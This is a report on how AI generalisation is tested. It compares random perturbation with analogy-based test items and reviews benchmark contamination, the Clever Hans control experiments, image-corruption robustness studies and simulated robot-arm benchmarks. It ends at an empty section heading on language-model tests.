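# Testing whether AI systems generalise: analogy-based tests and random input perturbation

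## Two ways to build a test of generalisation

Generalisation is the use of past experience to deal with something new. In artificial intelligence, the word covers abilities ranging from recognising a dog in an unfamiliar photograph to solving a kind of problem absent from the system's training data. Researchers mostly measure AI systems with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions or tasks with known answers, and report the share a system gets right. A test of generalisation also needs items that differ from what the system has already encountered, and the tester must be able to say how they differ.

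Testers make such items in two main ways. In random perturbation, they take an existing item, the seed, and alter it at random, for example by adding noise to a picture, misspelling a word or putting new numbers into a sum. In an analogy-based test, they design items that share certain chosen relations with the seed, or with the system's past experience more generally, and deliberately change other features. Either way, the new item is a variant of the seed, and testers hope that accuracy on variants is better evidence of how the system will perform in new situations than accuracy on the seeds.

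### What a high benchmark score leaves open

The most obvious worry is contamination, which means that the test items, or close copies of them, may be in the training data. Language models learn from enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, where benchmarks also circulate. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) reports contamination in a benchmark built from real bugs in open-source software projects. For some tasks, every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce either the original human fix or verbatim details of the problem statement. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro. The pass rate of leading models on its 731 public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* (2026) examines that benchmark too. The rise could come from skill or from exposure to the tasks, and we can't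 tell which from the score alone.

Training data can duplicate a test item without copying it exactly. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for training items that pose the same task as a test item in different words, or a broader task that the same algorithm solves. They searched all the later-stage training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose training data are public, and a 1% sample of its earlier training text. They found at least one such duplicate for 76% of the test problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises.

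Spiesberger and colleagues then trained models further on duplicates of one half of a benchmark and tested them on both halves. On MuSR, a benchmark of multi-step reasoning problems, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves, while accuracy on a related benchmark stayed flat. They call this shallow generalisation because the gain extends to new items of the same benchmark but mostly not to other benchmarks. Even at the rate of duplication they estimate for ordinary training data, about four items in 10,000, accuracy on unseen MuSR items rose by 10 to 11 points. Some transfer to the related benchmark may have occurred without showing in the scores, because Olmo 3 performed near chance on it (28%, against about 24% for guessing).

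These experiments bear on the suspicion that a system can answer a question it has never encountered by piecing together an answer from similar questions and their answers, without the general ability that the benchmark is supposed to measure. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls this "approximate retrieval", and Melanie Mitchell draws on his idea in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the written version of her keynote at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference.

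A shortcut is a feature that gives right answers on the usual items without the ability being tested. A system can rely on one without having seen a copy of the test. *How Can We Characterize Human Generalization and Distinguish It From Generalization in Machines?* (Thalmann and Schulz, 2025) mentions a neural network that "recognises" cows because the cows in its pictures always stand against green. Its score would stay high even if every test photograph were new, as long as the cows still stood against green.

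### Clever Hans and the control experiment

Psychologists' standard remedy for shortcuts is the control experiment, and their standard example is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany who tapped out answers to sums, calendar questions and musical problems with his hoof. A German board studied him in 1904 and concluded that his abilities were genuine because he could perform when his trainer was away, but this ruled out only a trick by the trainer.

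In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes testing the horse Hans by alternating trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present did. Shown a number card, Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it and in 8% of 49 trials when he did not. Because the two kinds of trial alternated, fatigue could not explain the failures. For addition, the owner whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 of 31 problems right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men repeated the problems knowing the totals.

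Tests with large blinders showed that Hans relied on seeing the questioner. He was right in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he could not. Mitchell describes the cue as the questioner's facial expression, but in Pfungst's account it was a very slight movement of the head. Without meaning to, the questioner bent forward a little after setting a problem, which started the tapping, and gave a tiny upward jerk when Hans reached the right number of taps.

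A control has to remove the cue completely. An earlier set of blinders was too small, and in 39 of 108 trials Pfungst could not tell whether the horse had seen the questioner. If one counts those doubtful trials as "not seen", as the owner did, Hans seems to answer correctly about half the time without seeing his questioner, and the true explanation looks false. Pfungst exposed Hans with a change aimed at one particular rival explanation. A tester who had instead reworded the questions in a thousand random ways would have recorded no drop in accuracy, since Pfungst found that Hans did just as well when the questioner asked no question, aloud or in thought.

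Mitchell draws six principles for AI evaluation from the study of animals and infants, and two of them are about building tests. One is to design control experiments for other strategies that could produce the same behaviour. The other is to write new variations of test items to probe robustness and generalisation. She thinks AI researchers largely ignore the controls, while varied items are becoming more common. Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, makes a similar complaint about animal research, where too many studies without proper controls for cueing still get through peer review a century after Clever Hans.

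### Random perturbation, defined

Let x be a seed and g a procedure that solves it, so that g(x) is the right answer. The tester fixes a set of changes, picks one of them, T, at random, and applies it:

x′ = T(x)

The set may contain only changes that preserve the method of solution, so g must still give the right answer to x′. A typo doesn't change the answer, so g(x′) = g(x), but when the numbers change, the tester uses the same g to compute the new answer.

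Random perturbation is attractive partly because it takes little work. A program can generate thousands of variants from one seed, and the tester needs no theory of how the system might be relying on a shortcut. But the test covers only the changes that happen to be in the set, as the case of Hans shows.

Current sets are fairly elaborate. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) uses six families of changes that preserve meaning. Some change the question's wording, spelling or format, others change the context around it, and others change the task instructions. Each family has several levels of severity, and a generated test must pass an acceptance check before it counts. A seventh family changes whether the question has an answer. It falls outside the definition above because no procedure that solved the seed could be relied on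 for the variant.

### What makes two problems analogous

In an analogy-based test, the designer picks a source, which is a seed or part of the system's past experience, and a target, which is the new item. The designer pairs each object sᵢ in the source with an object tᵢ in the target and chooses a set R of relations that carry over. For every relation r in R, if r(s₁, s₂) holds in the source, then r(t₁, t₂) holds in the target. Anything outside R may change, and the designer deliberately changes some of it.

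The account of analogy behind analogy-based tests comes from the psychologist Dedre Gentner. Her *Structure-Mapping* (1983) separates attributes, which belong to one object (the sun is yellow), from relations, which hold between two or more (the planet revolves around the sun). Someone who says that the atom is like the solar system maps the nucleus to the sun and the electron to the planet. The listener then drops attributes, such as being yellow, and tries to keep relations, such as one object revolving around another.

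Not every relation carries over to the atom, though. The sun is both more massive and hotter than the planet, but only the mass relation carries over. Gentner explains the difference by systematicity, a preference for relations that belong to a connected system. Mass, attraction and orbit depend on one another, so if the planet were more massive than the sun, the sun would revolve around it. Which of them is hotter does not affect the orbit.

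In her simplest example, the analogy 3 : 6 :: 2 : 4 is no better than 3 : 6 :: 200 : 400, although 3 has more in common with 2 than with 200. Only the relation "twice as great as" counts. So an arithmetic problem with new numbers is already analogous to its seed, and the two constructions can produce the same item. In random perturbation, the tester draws replacements from a list, whereas in an analogy-based test the tester decides which relations to keep and which features to drop.

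Mitchell (2021), in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that situations do not come already divided into objects, attributes and relations. For example, "bridge" could be an attribute of the Golden Gate, an object in its own right, or a relation between San Francisco and Marin County, and people switch between these readings as the comparison requires. A designer who writes down R has chosen one reading, but a solver may reasonably have chosen another, so a "wrong" answer does not necessarily mean the solver failed to see the analogy.

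The other complication is that people are poor at finding analogies unprompted. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, describes a study in which participants needed a persuasive comparison for a new scenario and could draw on a popular film they had seen. When the scenario resembled the film on the surface, 70% of participants used it, compared with 30% when only the relations matched. A system that fails an analogy-based item may therefore have failed either to recall the right source or to map it onto the new case. Testers can separate these two failures by showing the source alongside the item.

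### How people generalise

Thalmann and Schulz describe three mechanisms people use to deal with new objects. People apply simple rules, such as "a small nose means Family A". They judge a new object by its similarity to examples they remember. They also apply abstract rules, which extend a pattern to a different kind of material. For example, seven-month-old infants can learn an ABA pattern from one set of syllables and recognise it in syllables they have not heard before.

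Simple rules and similarity work inside a known range of features, and most random perturbations stay within that range. An analogy-based test can go outside it, where similarity to remembered examples helps little. Thalmann and Schulz find all three mechanisms in AI systems too, but these systems extract and apply patterns differently from people, sometimes with better results and sometimes worse.

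People also generalise imperfectly. Thalmann and Schulz cite an experiment in which humans and rats learned to sort stimuli into categories that no simple rule could separate. Both learned the training items equally well, but on new items the rats did about as well as before and the humans did much worse, apparently because they relied too much on rules. People also tend to treat a quadratic relation as if it were linear. Humans as well as machines will lose marks on a test that penalises over-applying a rule, so a human comparison group is worth having.

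### One sum, four cells

In one seed problem, a shop has 3 boxes with 12 pens in each, so it has 36 pens. The problem's surface is its wording, names, numbers and format. Its structure is the relations and rules that determine the solution, here equal groups and a total. A new problem can keep or change each of these, which gives a grid of four cells. The grid is this report's own and is not established in the literature, though Gentner sorts comparisons in a similar way, by how many attributes and how many relations two things share.

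| | Structure same | Structure changed |
|---|---|---|
| Surface same | 3 boxes of 12 pens: 36 | 3 boxes, the first with 12 pens and each with 12 more than the last: 12 + 24 + 36 = 72 |
| Surface changed | 5 trams with 40 seats each: 200 | 3 trams, the first with 40 seats and each with 10 more than the last: 40 + 50 + 60 = 150 |

Some tests lie between the cells. "3 boxes of 12 pnes" is just outside the top left corner. "4 boxes of 15 pens", with the answer 60, is also just outside it, although it changes the seed more than a typo does. The growing-boxes problem needs an extra clause, so its surface is not exactly the same as the seed's.

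Three kinds of solver would get different results on these problems. The first has memorised that the answer to the pen problem is 36, so it gets the version with the typo right but fails when the numbers change. It might also have passed the tram problem if that had kept the numbers 3 and 12, which is a reason to change the numbers along with the setting. The second multiplies whatever two numbers it finds. It gets the typo, the new numbers and the trams right, but wrongly answers 36 for the growing boxes. The third works out what each box holds and adds the amounts, and it gets every problem right.

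So nothing in the left-hand column can distinguish a solver that multiplies by habit from one that follows the problem. Both will appear robust under random perturbation, which by definition stays in that column. A change of structure separates them, but 12 + 24 + 36 is more work than 3 × 12, so a solver that understands the problem perfectly may still slip in the addition. A sensible control is to test the solver on the addition alone as well. The same difficulty affects every counterfactual task, that is, a familiar task with one of its rules replaced, such as a letter puzzle with the alphabet in a new order.

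### The performance gap, and what an average hides

The usual way to report such results is the performance gap:

performance gap = accuracy on the seeds − accuracy on their variants

A system that solves 90% of the seeds and 75% of the variants has a gap of 15 percentage points. The position paper *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) defines the same gap for a single question, as the score on the original phrasing minus the mean score over its rephrasings. If a model answers the original and six of ten rephrasings correctly, the gap is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

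A large gap is a warning sign if the variants are not inherently harder. A small gap is more difficult to interpret. In the MuSR result above, training on copies of half the benchmark raised scores on both halves equally, so comparing old items with new ones in the same style would have revealed no problem. On MBPP, exact copies added 17 points on the items they duplicated and 9 on the rest, a difference a tester might notice. Reworded copies added 2 points on the duplicated items and 7 on the rest, which would have shifted the gap in the reassuring direction.

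The gap is also an average, or a difference of two averages, and *Not a Number* (Burnell, Burden and colleagues, 2022) gives a good reason to distrust averages. Imagine two self-driving cars that each complete about 62.5% of their journeys safely. One drives almost perfectly in good visibility but struggles on winding roads in heavy fog. The other copes fairly well in any weather but occasionally crashes for no apparent reason. The average doesn't show this difference, which matters because only the first car's owner can use the weather forecast to avoid unsafe trips.

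Average scores also depend on the mix of items. Burnell and colleagues imagine an agent that navigates to a reward in 50 of 100 trials, and a tester who then adds 1,000 trials with the reward directly in front of the agent. If the agent passes all of those, its score rises from 50% to about 95%, even though it navigates no better.

Their remedy is to label each test item with its features and measure success across combinations of them. Relevant features, such as fog, should make the task harder, while irrelevant ones, such as an obstacle's colour, should make no difference. They tested 68 agents from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition with tasks modelled on animal cognition, on 99 simple tasks in which the agent had to fetch a reward in an open arena. Two agents, Sparklemotion and Juohmaru, had similar success rates, but Juohmaru did well when the reward was large and close. Sparklemotion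 was unpredictable almost everywhere and did better with rewards on its left than on its right, which should not matter.

For a tester with the pens grid, the equivalent is to report accuracy for each cell. If a system fails only on growing boxes, the tester can state that limit and plan around it, which isn't possible when a system with the same average accuracy has failures scattered over every cell. The method depends on the tester choosing the right features and having items for each combination of them. The Animal-AI data had uneven coverage, with most rewards at medium distances and none at some distances.

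### New to whom?

All of this assumes that the tester knows what the system has already seen, because an item is new only relative to that. But the training data of AI systems is vast and often secret, and even developers who can search their own data learn less than one might hope. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, describes a search of all the training data for runs of eight word pieces that matched text in 208 benchmarks. At most 0.026% of the documents in any source matched, and most of the matches that the developers removed were near-exact copies.

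That is reassuring about near-exact copies but little else. Spiesberger and colleagues ran several published filters on the reworded duplicates they had found, and together the filters removed about 11% of the CodeForces pairs and under 1% of the MBPP pairs. Their duplicate counts are lower bounds, because they searched only a sample of the earlier training text and the language model that judged the matches missed some duplicates.

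An item can therefore be new to different degrees. A tester may be able to show that the training data contain no copy of it or, with more effort, no rewording of it. The claim that they contain nothing solvable by the same method is much stronger. If a model's training data are secret, outsiders cannot establish any of these claims by searching, but they can design items that are likely to be new. Psychologists have long done this with artificial objects unlike anything their participants know, and Thalmann and Schulz want the same discipline in comparisons of humans and machines. They ask for a clear definition of the ability and how to measure it, tasks unfamiliar to both the humans and the machines, and tasks from several domains, so that expertise in one is not mistaken for the ability itself. They regard the ARC puzzles, in which the solver must work out an unstated rule from a few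 examples, as a first step. Testers who want more certainty can train a system themselves on data they have chosen, but it will be smaller than the models people use.

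## Disturbed images and robot scenes

Researchers have often known exactly which data their image classifiers learned from. They train many classifiers on ImageNet, a public collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, and test them on other photographs from the same collection. This means they can tell fairly easily what is new about a disturbed photograph, and can check whether a classifier that works well despite artificial noise and fog is any better at handling real changes.

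### Fifteen ways to spoil a photograph

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) corrupts ImageNet's validation photographs in 15 ways. Some corruptions add noise, such as the grain of a picture taken in low light. Others blur the image, draw snow, frost or fog over it, or degrade it digitally, for example by compressing it. Each corruption has five levels of severity, so the resulting benchmark, ImageNet-C, has 75 versions of the test. The correct label never changes, and where possible the corruption varies from image to image (every fog cloud is different). ImageNet-C therefore applies random perturbations in the sense defined earlier.

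The aim was to measure average performance under changes that are common in ordinary photographs. Many earlier studies had instead measured worst-case performance using adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes computed to fool a particular classifier. Hendrycks and Dietterich also discouraged researchers from training on the 15 corruptions. Earlier experiments had found that training on one type of blur was not enough to make a classifier handle other blurs, so a good score after training on the test corruptions would overstate a classifier's robustness.

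Fog usually hides an object more thoroughly than a change of brightness does. To make the corruptions comparable, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide each classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. The corruption error for corruption c is

CE(c) = [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c)] / [A(1,c) + … + A(5,c)]

where E(s,c) is the classifier's error rate at severity s and A(s,c) is AlexNet's. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

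A classifier can have a lower corruption error than AlexNet simply because it is more accurate on clean photographs. Suppose that it gets 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% of foggy images wrong as the fog thickens, and that AlexNet gets 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% wrong. The sums are 250 and 350, so the classifier's corruption error for fog is 250/350, or about 71%. Suppose also that the classifier gets 24% of clean photographs wrong and AlexNet 44%. Subtracting the clean error at each of the five severities leaves 250 − 120 = 130 and 350 − 220 = 130, so fog increases the two networks' total error by the same amount.

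Hendrycks and Dietterich call the version with the subtraction the relative corruption error, and their real results resembled this example. ResNet-50, a standard network of the time, had an mCE of 76.7% but a relative mCE of 105%, so it lost slightly more accuracy to corruption than AlexNet did. Networks had improved on corrupted photographs mostly by getting better at recognising photographs in general. Some newer and larger designs improved on both measures. ResNeXt-50, for example, had almost the same clean error as ResNet-50 but a relative mCE of 88.6%.

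The mean also hides large differences between types of corruption. ResNet-50's corruption error was 57% for brightness and 89% for an imitation of frosted glass. *CNS-Bench* (2025) reports that the ranking of classifiers can change between the seven severity levels of its contrast corruption, which a single averaged score does not show.

### From artificial fog to new photographs

A classifier in use will meet many changes that no program has imitated, such as unfamiliar scenes and differently composed pictures. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) examined 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 test conditions to see whether robustness to artificial changes carries over to such cases. They call a distribution shift synthetic if it comes from modifying existing images and natural if the images are unmodified. One of their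 seven natural shifts is ImageNetV2, a second test set that other researchers made by repeating ImageNet's collection process. People do about equally well on both sets, so harder photographs don't explain a classifier's loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2.

Comparing accuracies on the new photographs is not enough, for the reason that the AlexNet example illustrates. Taori and colleagues imagine one classifier that falls from 80% on the original test to 75% on the shifted one, and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second has the higher accuracy after the shift, but it has lost 14 points and the first has lost 5. They therefore ask how much better a classifier does than its original accuracy would lead one to expect:

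ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here ρ is the effective robustness, acc₁ is accuracy on the original test, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted test, and β is the acc₂ that ordinary classifiers with the same acc₁ achieve. β comes from a line fitted, on suitably rescaled axes, to the results of 78 classifiers with no special robustness training. For ImageNetV2, the line fitted almost perfectly.

Suppose the line predicted 69% for a classifier with 80% on the original test and 80% for one with 90%. The two imaginary classifiers would then have effective robustness of +6 and −4 points. The performance gap defined earlier would rank them the same way, but it counts every lost point equally. Effective robustness accounts for the normal loss, which varies with the starting accuracy.

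Robustness to image corruptions only weakly predicted robustness on ImageNetV2. Across the classifiers outside the standard group, the correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.24, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. For adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Several classifiers resisted artificial corruption well but showed little or no effective robustness on the new photographs.

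The result concerns an average over many corruptions, and Taori and colleagues note that individual corruptions may be better predictors. Brightness and Gaussian blur were more predictive than most. But training classifiers with those two changes did not make them substantially more robust on the new datasets, so the correlation does not show how to improve robustness.

Training on much more data was the main exception, though an unreliable one. On ImageNetV2, the best classifier trained this way lost 7.5 points of accuracy instead of the expected 8.6, but another, trained on 300 times the usual amount of data, showed no benefit. High effective robustness can also be useless in practice. On a test made from neighbouring video frames, classifiers trained against adversarial examples had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But that training lowered overall accuracy so much that ResNet-50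 models trained this way scored 8.5 points lower on the shifted frames than those trained without it.

### The dispute over paintings and shopfronts

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) replied to an early version of Taori and colleagues' work within months. It introduced four new datasets and tested several methods, including data augmentation, in which a classifier trains on altered copies of its training images. One augmentation technique, AugMix, applies random mixtures of simple operations. Another, DeepAugment, which the paper introduced, passes each image through an image-processing network after randomly distorting that network's internal workings. Neither technique uses the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

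The first dataset, ImageNet-R, has 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet categories. A ResNet-50 misclassified 63.9% of them. Training with both augmentation techniques cut that to 53.2%, while the error on ordinary photographs of the same categories barely changed (7.9% before, 8.0% after). Artificial changes in training therefore improved accuracy on images that people had made for their own purposes, and higher accuracy on ordinary photographs could not explain the gain.

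They also gathered 1,000 photographs that were already blurry, as a direct check on the artificial blurs. Every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these photographs.

Classifiers trained on Google Street View images of shopfronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico misclassified 27.2% of similar images and 56.7% of images from France. The best augmentation technique reduced the French error rate only to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1%. On a dataset of clothing photographs that varied the viewpoint, zoom and amount of the garment hidden, no method improved performance much more than its gains on ordinary test images would predict.

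Hendrycks and colleagues explain the pattern by texture. Image classifiers rely heavily on texture, augmentation tends to scramble it, and paintings and blurred photographs have unusual texture. French shopfronts differ in their architecture and design, and scrambling texture does not imitate those differences. The explanation is plausible and fits all four datasets, but they developed it partly by looking at the same results.

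In the updated version of their work, Taori and colleagues also analysed ImageNet-R and found that the classifier trained with both techniques had 11.2 points of effective robustness. They therefore accept the main finding of the reply. The two groups still disagree about how much weight to give ImageNetV2, whose photographs look much like ImageNet's own. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a reanalysis which found that biases in how ImageNetV2 was built account for much of the drop in accuracy, and that correcting for them reduces the drop from 11–14% to 3.6%. If that is right, the drop that robustness to corruption failed to predict was partly an artefact.

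A weakness of ImageNet-R is that its renditions, such as drawings and paintings, may not be new to every network tested. One large network's error on it fell from 57.5% to 24.2% after training on about a billion Instagram images. ImageNet's collectors had deliberately excluded drawings and paintings, but people post them on Instagram, so Hendrycks and colleagues could not tell whether the renditions were a distribution shift for that network.

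### Vision tests since 2025

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, studied segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They tested models trained on ordinary driving scenes on both artificially corrupted scenes and real photographs of night, rain, snow and fog. The overall correlation between performance on the two was 0.759, and they conclude that artificial corruption is a reliable proxy for real-world corruption.

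The individual correlations are less encouraging. Performance under artificial snow correlated with performance in real snow at 0.867, but the correlation was only 0.349 between artificial and real fog, and 0.270 between the brightness corruption and real night scenes. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog much better (0.680) than artificial fog did, so a corruption's name is evidently a poor guide to which real conditions it represents.

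A more basic problem with the overall figure of 0.759 is that Agnihotri and colleagues correlate raw scores, and a model that is good at segmenting streets will tend to do well on both sets of images whether or not it is robust. Taori and colleagues introduced effective robustness to remove that effect. The correlation supports using artificial corruption to choose among models, which may be all a developer needs, but it doesn't show that a model made more robust to artificial corruption will lose less performance in real bad weather.

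Results for newer and larger models are also mixed. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) finds that foundation models, large models trained on broad data, do well on datasets in which researchers control the shift but are often less effective on real-world ones. Augmentation sometimes beat them when the data contained no misleading correlation between a feature and the label. Such correlations, called shortcuts in this report, were much harder to overcome than the other shifts, even when several of those were combined. *CNS-Bench* reports that a ResNet-50 did better on shifted real photographs after further training, half of it on synthetic images, with no significant loss on ImageNet.

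On this evidence, artificial disturbance can predict and even improve performance on real images when it changes the same property that differs in those images, such as sharpness or texture. The evidence for a general robustness that carries over from one kind of change to any other is weak. This is hard to test further with photographs because a new dataset usually changes many things at once. In a simulated robot scene, the tester can change one thing at a time, such as the camera's position.

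### Four levels of novelty for a robot arm

A robot policy is the program that turns camera images, and usually an instruction, into movements. *VIMA* (Jiang, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) introduces VIMA-Bench, a test for such policies in which a simulated arm works on a tabletop. The instructions mix words and pictures, for example "put" followed by an image of one object, then "into" and an image of a container. The test has 17 kinds of task, and a program can generate thousands of versions of each. The policy learns from recorded demonstrations of 13 kinds and never trains on the other four.

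Testing then proceeds through four levels:

1. The instructions are word for word those of the training data, and only the positions of the objects are random.
2. The objects and textures are familiar but appear in new combinations.
3. Some objects and textures are new.
4. The task itself is new, with a new form of instruction.

Level 1 is a random perturbation. From level 2 onwards, the test looks more like an analogy, since the policy has to apply a relation such as "put this into that" to objects it has not handled in that role. Some tasks make this explicit with invented words like "dax" and "blicket", which the instruction defines with a picture and then uses. A policy can't have already learned what a dax is, so it can succeed only by applying a known kind of instruction to whatever the picture shows.

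Jiang and colleagues' own policy, also called VIMA, breaks the scene into separate objects before selecting an action. Its performance fell much less than that of the other policies as the levels rose, and on the new tasks it succeeded up to 2.9 times as often as they did with the same training data. This suggests that how a policy represents a scene affects how far it generalises, though Jiang and colleagues had to adapt the other policies to the benchmark themselves.

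Each level is described as strictly harder than the one before because it departs further from the training data. The levels show how far a policy generalises, but a drop in performance between levels 2 and 3 could come from the new shapes or the new textures. To find out which, a tester has to change one factor at a time.

### Seven factors, changed one at a time

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks such as picking up a can of soup and putting it in a basket. Many policies succeed on LIBERO more than 90% of the time. LIBERO-Plus has 10,030 disturbed versions of LIBERO's tasks, divided among seven factors. The table gives results for a version of OpenVLA-OFT that succeeds on 97.6% of the undisturbed tasks. The last column is for a policy that Fei and colleagues trained further on more than 20,000 successful runs,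 which they generated with the same automated method as the test.

| Factor | What changes | Success before | Success after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | distance, position or angle of the outside camera | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Robot | starting angles of the arm's joints | 21.7% | 30.3% |
| Language | wording and complexity of the instruction | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Light | colour, direction, highlights, shadows | 92.7% | 94.9% |
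| Background | textures of the room and work surface | 91.0% | 93.9% |
| Noise | blur and other distortions of the image | 78.6% | 89.3% |
| Layout | extra objects, or a different position for the target | 68.7% | 77.6% |

The further training solved most of the camera problem but left most of the robot problem. Comparisons between rows need care, though, because there is no common scale for a moved camera and a bent elbow in the robot's arm. Fei and colleagues call their disturbances modest, yet some put the camera at twice its usual distance. A gentler range for the camera and a harsher one for the lights might have reversed the order.

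OpenVLA-OFT's high score under changed lighting in the table comes partly from the camera on the robot's wrist, which sits so close to the object that room lighting hardly alters what it records. The standard version succeeded 85.8% of the time, while a version without the wrist camera succeeded 68.2% of the time. With the outside camera blacked out, policies with a wrist camera still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials.

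Rewording the instructions did relatively little harm. To check whether this was because the policies understood them well, Fei and colleagues deleted the instruction altogether. OpenVLA-OFT still did about as well as before on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, and its success fell substantially only on the group with long, multi-step tasks. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup in the same scene, success dropped almost to zero, and the robot tended to keep reaching for the soup.

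As with Clever Hans, rewording could not have exposed the problem. Swapping the soup for the sauce exposes it because the swap changes which action is correct while leaving the scene and most of the sentence unchanged. This kind of small structural change belongs in any test where researchers want to interpret a high score on rewording.

Later policies have raised the scores, again unevenly. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a policy that succeeds on 96.75% of LIBERO tasks and 80.03% of LIBERO-Plus tasks without training on disturbed scenes, close to the 79.5% overall that Fei and colleagues reached with such training. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) presents a policy that describes movements relative to the current view of the scene instead of in fixed room coordinates. It reaches 69.7% under camera changes and 66.0% under changes to the robot's starting position. Fei and colleagues' further-trained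 policy did much better under camera changes but much worse under changes to the starting position.

### Training on disturbances and testing on other tasks

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) is designed partly to test whether a policy that learns to cope with a disturbance on some tasks can also cope with it on others. It reserves eight of LIBERO's 40 tasks for testing. It also adds 42 types of disturbance, of which 22 are in place before the robot starts and 20 occur while it is working, such as the basket being moved halfway through. Human reviewers watched robots attempt each disturbed task and removed the invalid ones.

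The transfer experiment used π0.5, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence, and five families of disturbance. The researchers trained it on eight of the other tasks, with only ten demonstrations each, then tested it on the reserved tasks. The last column of the table shows the share of the original failures that the training removed, calculated from the reported success rates and gains.

| Disturbance | Before | After | Gain in points | Failures removed |
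|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the object to pick up | 61.9% | 68.8% | 6.9 | 18% |
| Position of the place to put it | 71.0% | 73.2% | 2.1 | 7% |
| Obstacle in the path | 19.8% | 96.3% | 76.5 | 95% |
| Camera calibration | 8.1% | 20.8% | 12.7 | 14% |
| State of the robot | 78.7% | 91.7% | 12.9 | 61% |

The training almost eliminated failures caused by an obstacle, but the policy still failed about four times in five when the camera calibration changed. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* suggests that robustness transfers well when the disturbance leaves the task's constraints stable, and poorly when the policy must relearn how its movements should relate to what it sees. This is only a reasonable guess, because it is based on just five families.

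It also counts the 73.2% success rate for a moved destination as good transfer, but the policy already managed 71.0% without the training, so the gain was only 2.2 points. For camera calibration, an untrained rival, Cosmos Policy, reached 57.1%, far above the trained policy. This shows that the disturbance can be handled, at least some of the time, and these demonstrations seem to have been a poor way to teach π0.5 to do so.

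Two limits apply to the whole table. The reserved tasks were new only to the additional training, since π0.5 already succeeded on 93.3% of them undisturbed. The same five families of disturbance also appear to be used for both training and testing. The 96.3% result therefore shows that a policy trained to avoid obstacles on some tasks can avoid them on other familiar tasks. Testing whether it can handle a new kind of obstacle would require obstacles that differ from those used in training.

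### Are disturbances interchangeable?

Testers often write as if different disturbances had something in common. They assume this when they average results into a single robustness score, and when they claim that training has made a system "robust", they assume that the benefit extends beyond the disturbances in the training data. A little evidence supports this. Fei and colleagues' further training raised the scores for all seven factors, and every method that helped with ImageNet-C's corruptions also helped with real blur.

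But that same further training also provides the best evidence on the other side. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested an OpenVLA-OFT policy trained on LIBERO-Plus data and a comparable version trained without it. The training had added almost 12 points on LIBERO-Plus, but this gain disappeared on the new benchmark, where the two policies averaged 59.2% and 59.3% when disturbances were present from the start, and 63.8% and 64.3% when they occurred during the task.

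Disturbances with the same name may differ between benchmarks. The training had raised success under LIBERO-Plus's camera changes to 92.8%, but the policy trained this way scored 0% on one group of tasks in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* under that benchmark's static camera change. The timing of a disturbance can matter as much as its type. A policy called LingBot-VA succeeded 6.3% of the time when the camera was different from the start and 60.8% when it changed partway through. When the destination was moved instead, the policy did better if the move was there from the start (56.7%) than if it came partway through (29.2%).

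The average of such results depends heavily on how many disturbances of each type the tester happened to include, a problem Burnell and colleagues identified with average scores in general. A tester who expects a robot's camera to move should therefore test with a moved camera and report that result separately. Some researchers argue that disturbances of text, unlike those of robot scenes, do have similar effects.

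Testing each factor separately is not enough if several can change together. If two disturbances act independently, their effects should multiply. For example, if one leaves 80% of the normal success rate and another leaves 70%, both together should leave 56%. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of disturbances, with 2,000 trials for each, and found consistently lower success than this rule predicts.

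One combination of disturbances in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* had a far more extreme effect. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 69.6% of the time under one disturbance and 94.2% under the other, so one would expect it to succeed about two-thirds of the time under both. It succeeded only 12.5% of the time, and four other policies with quite different designs scored between 9.2% and 12.9%. There are eight test tasks, so a policy that always succeeded on one and always failed on the other seven would also score 12.5%. Similar scores from such different policies may mean that the combined scenes make most of the tasks close to impossible, and a tester would have to rule that out before attributing the failures to the policies.

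## Reworded and noisy questions for language models

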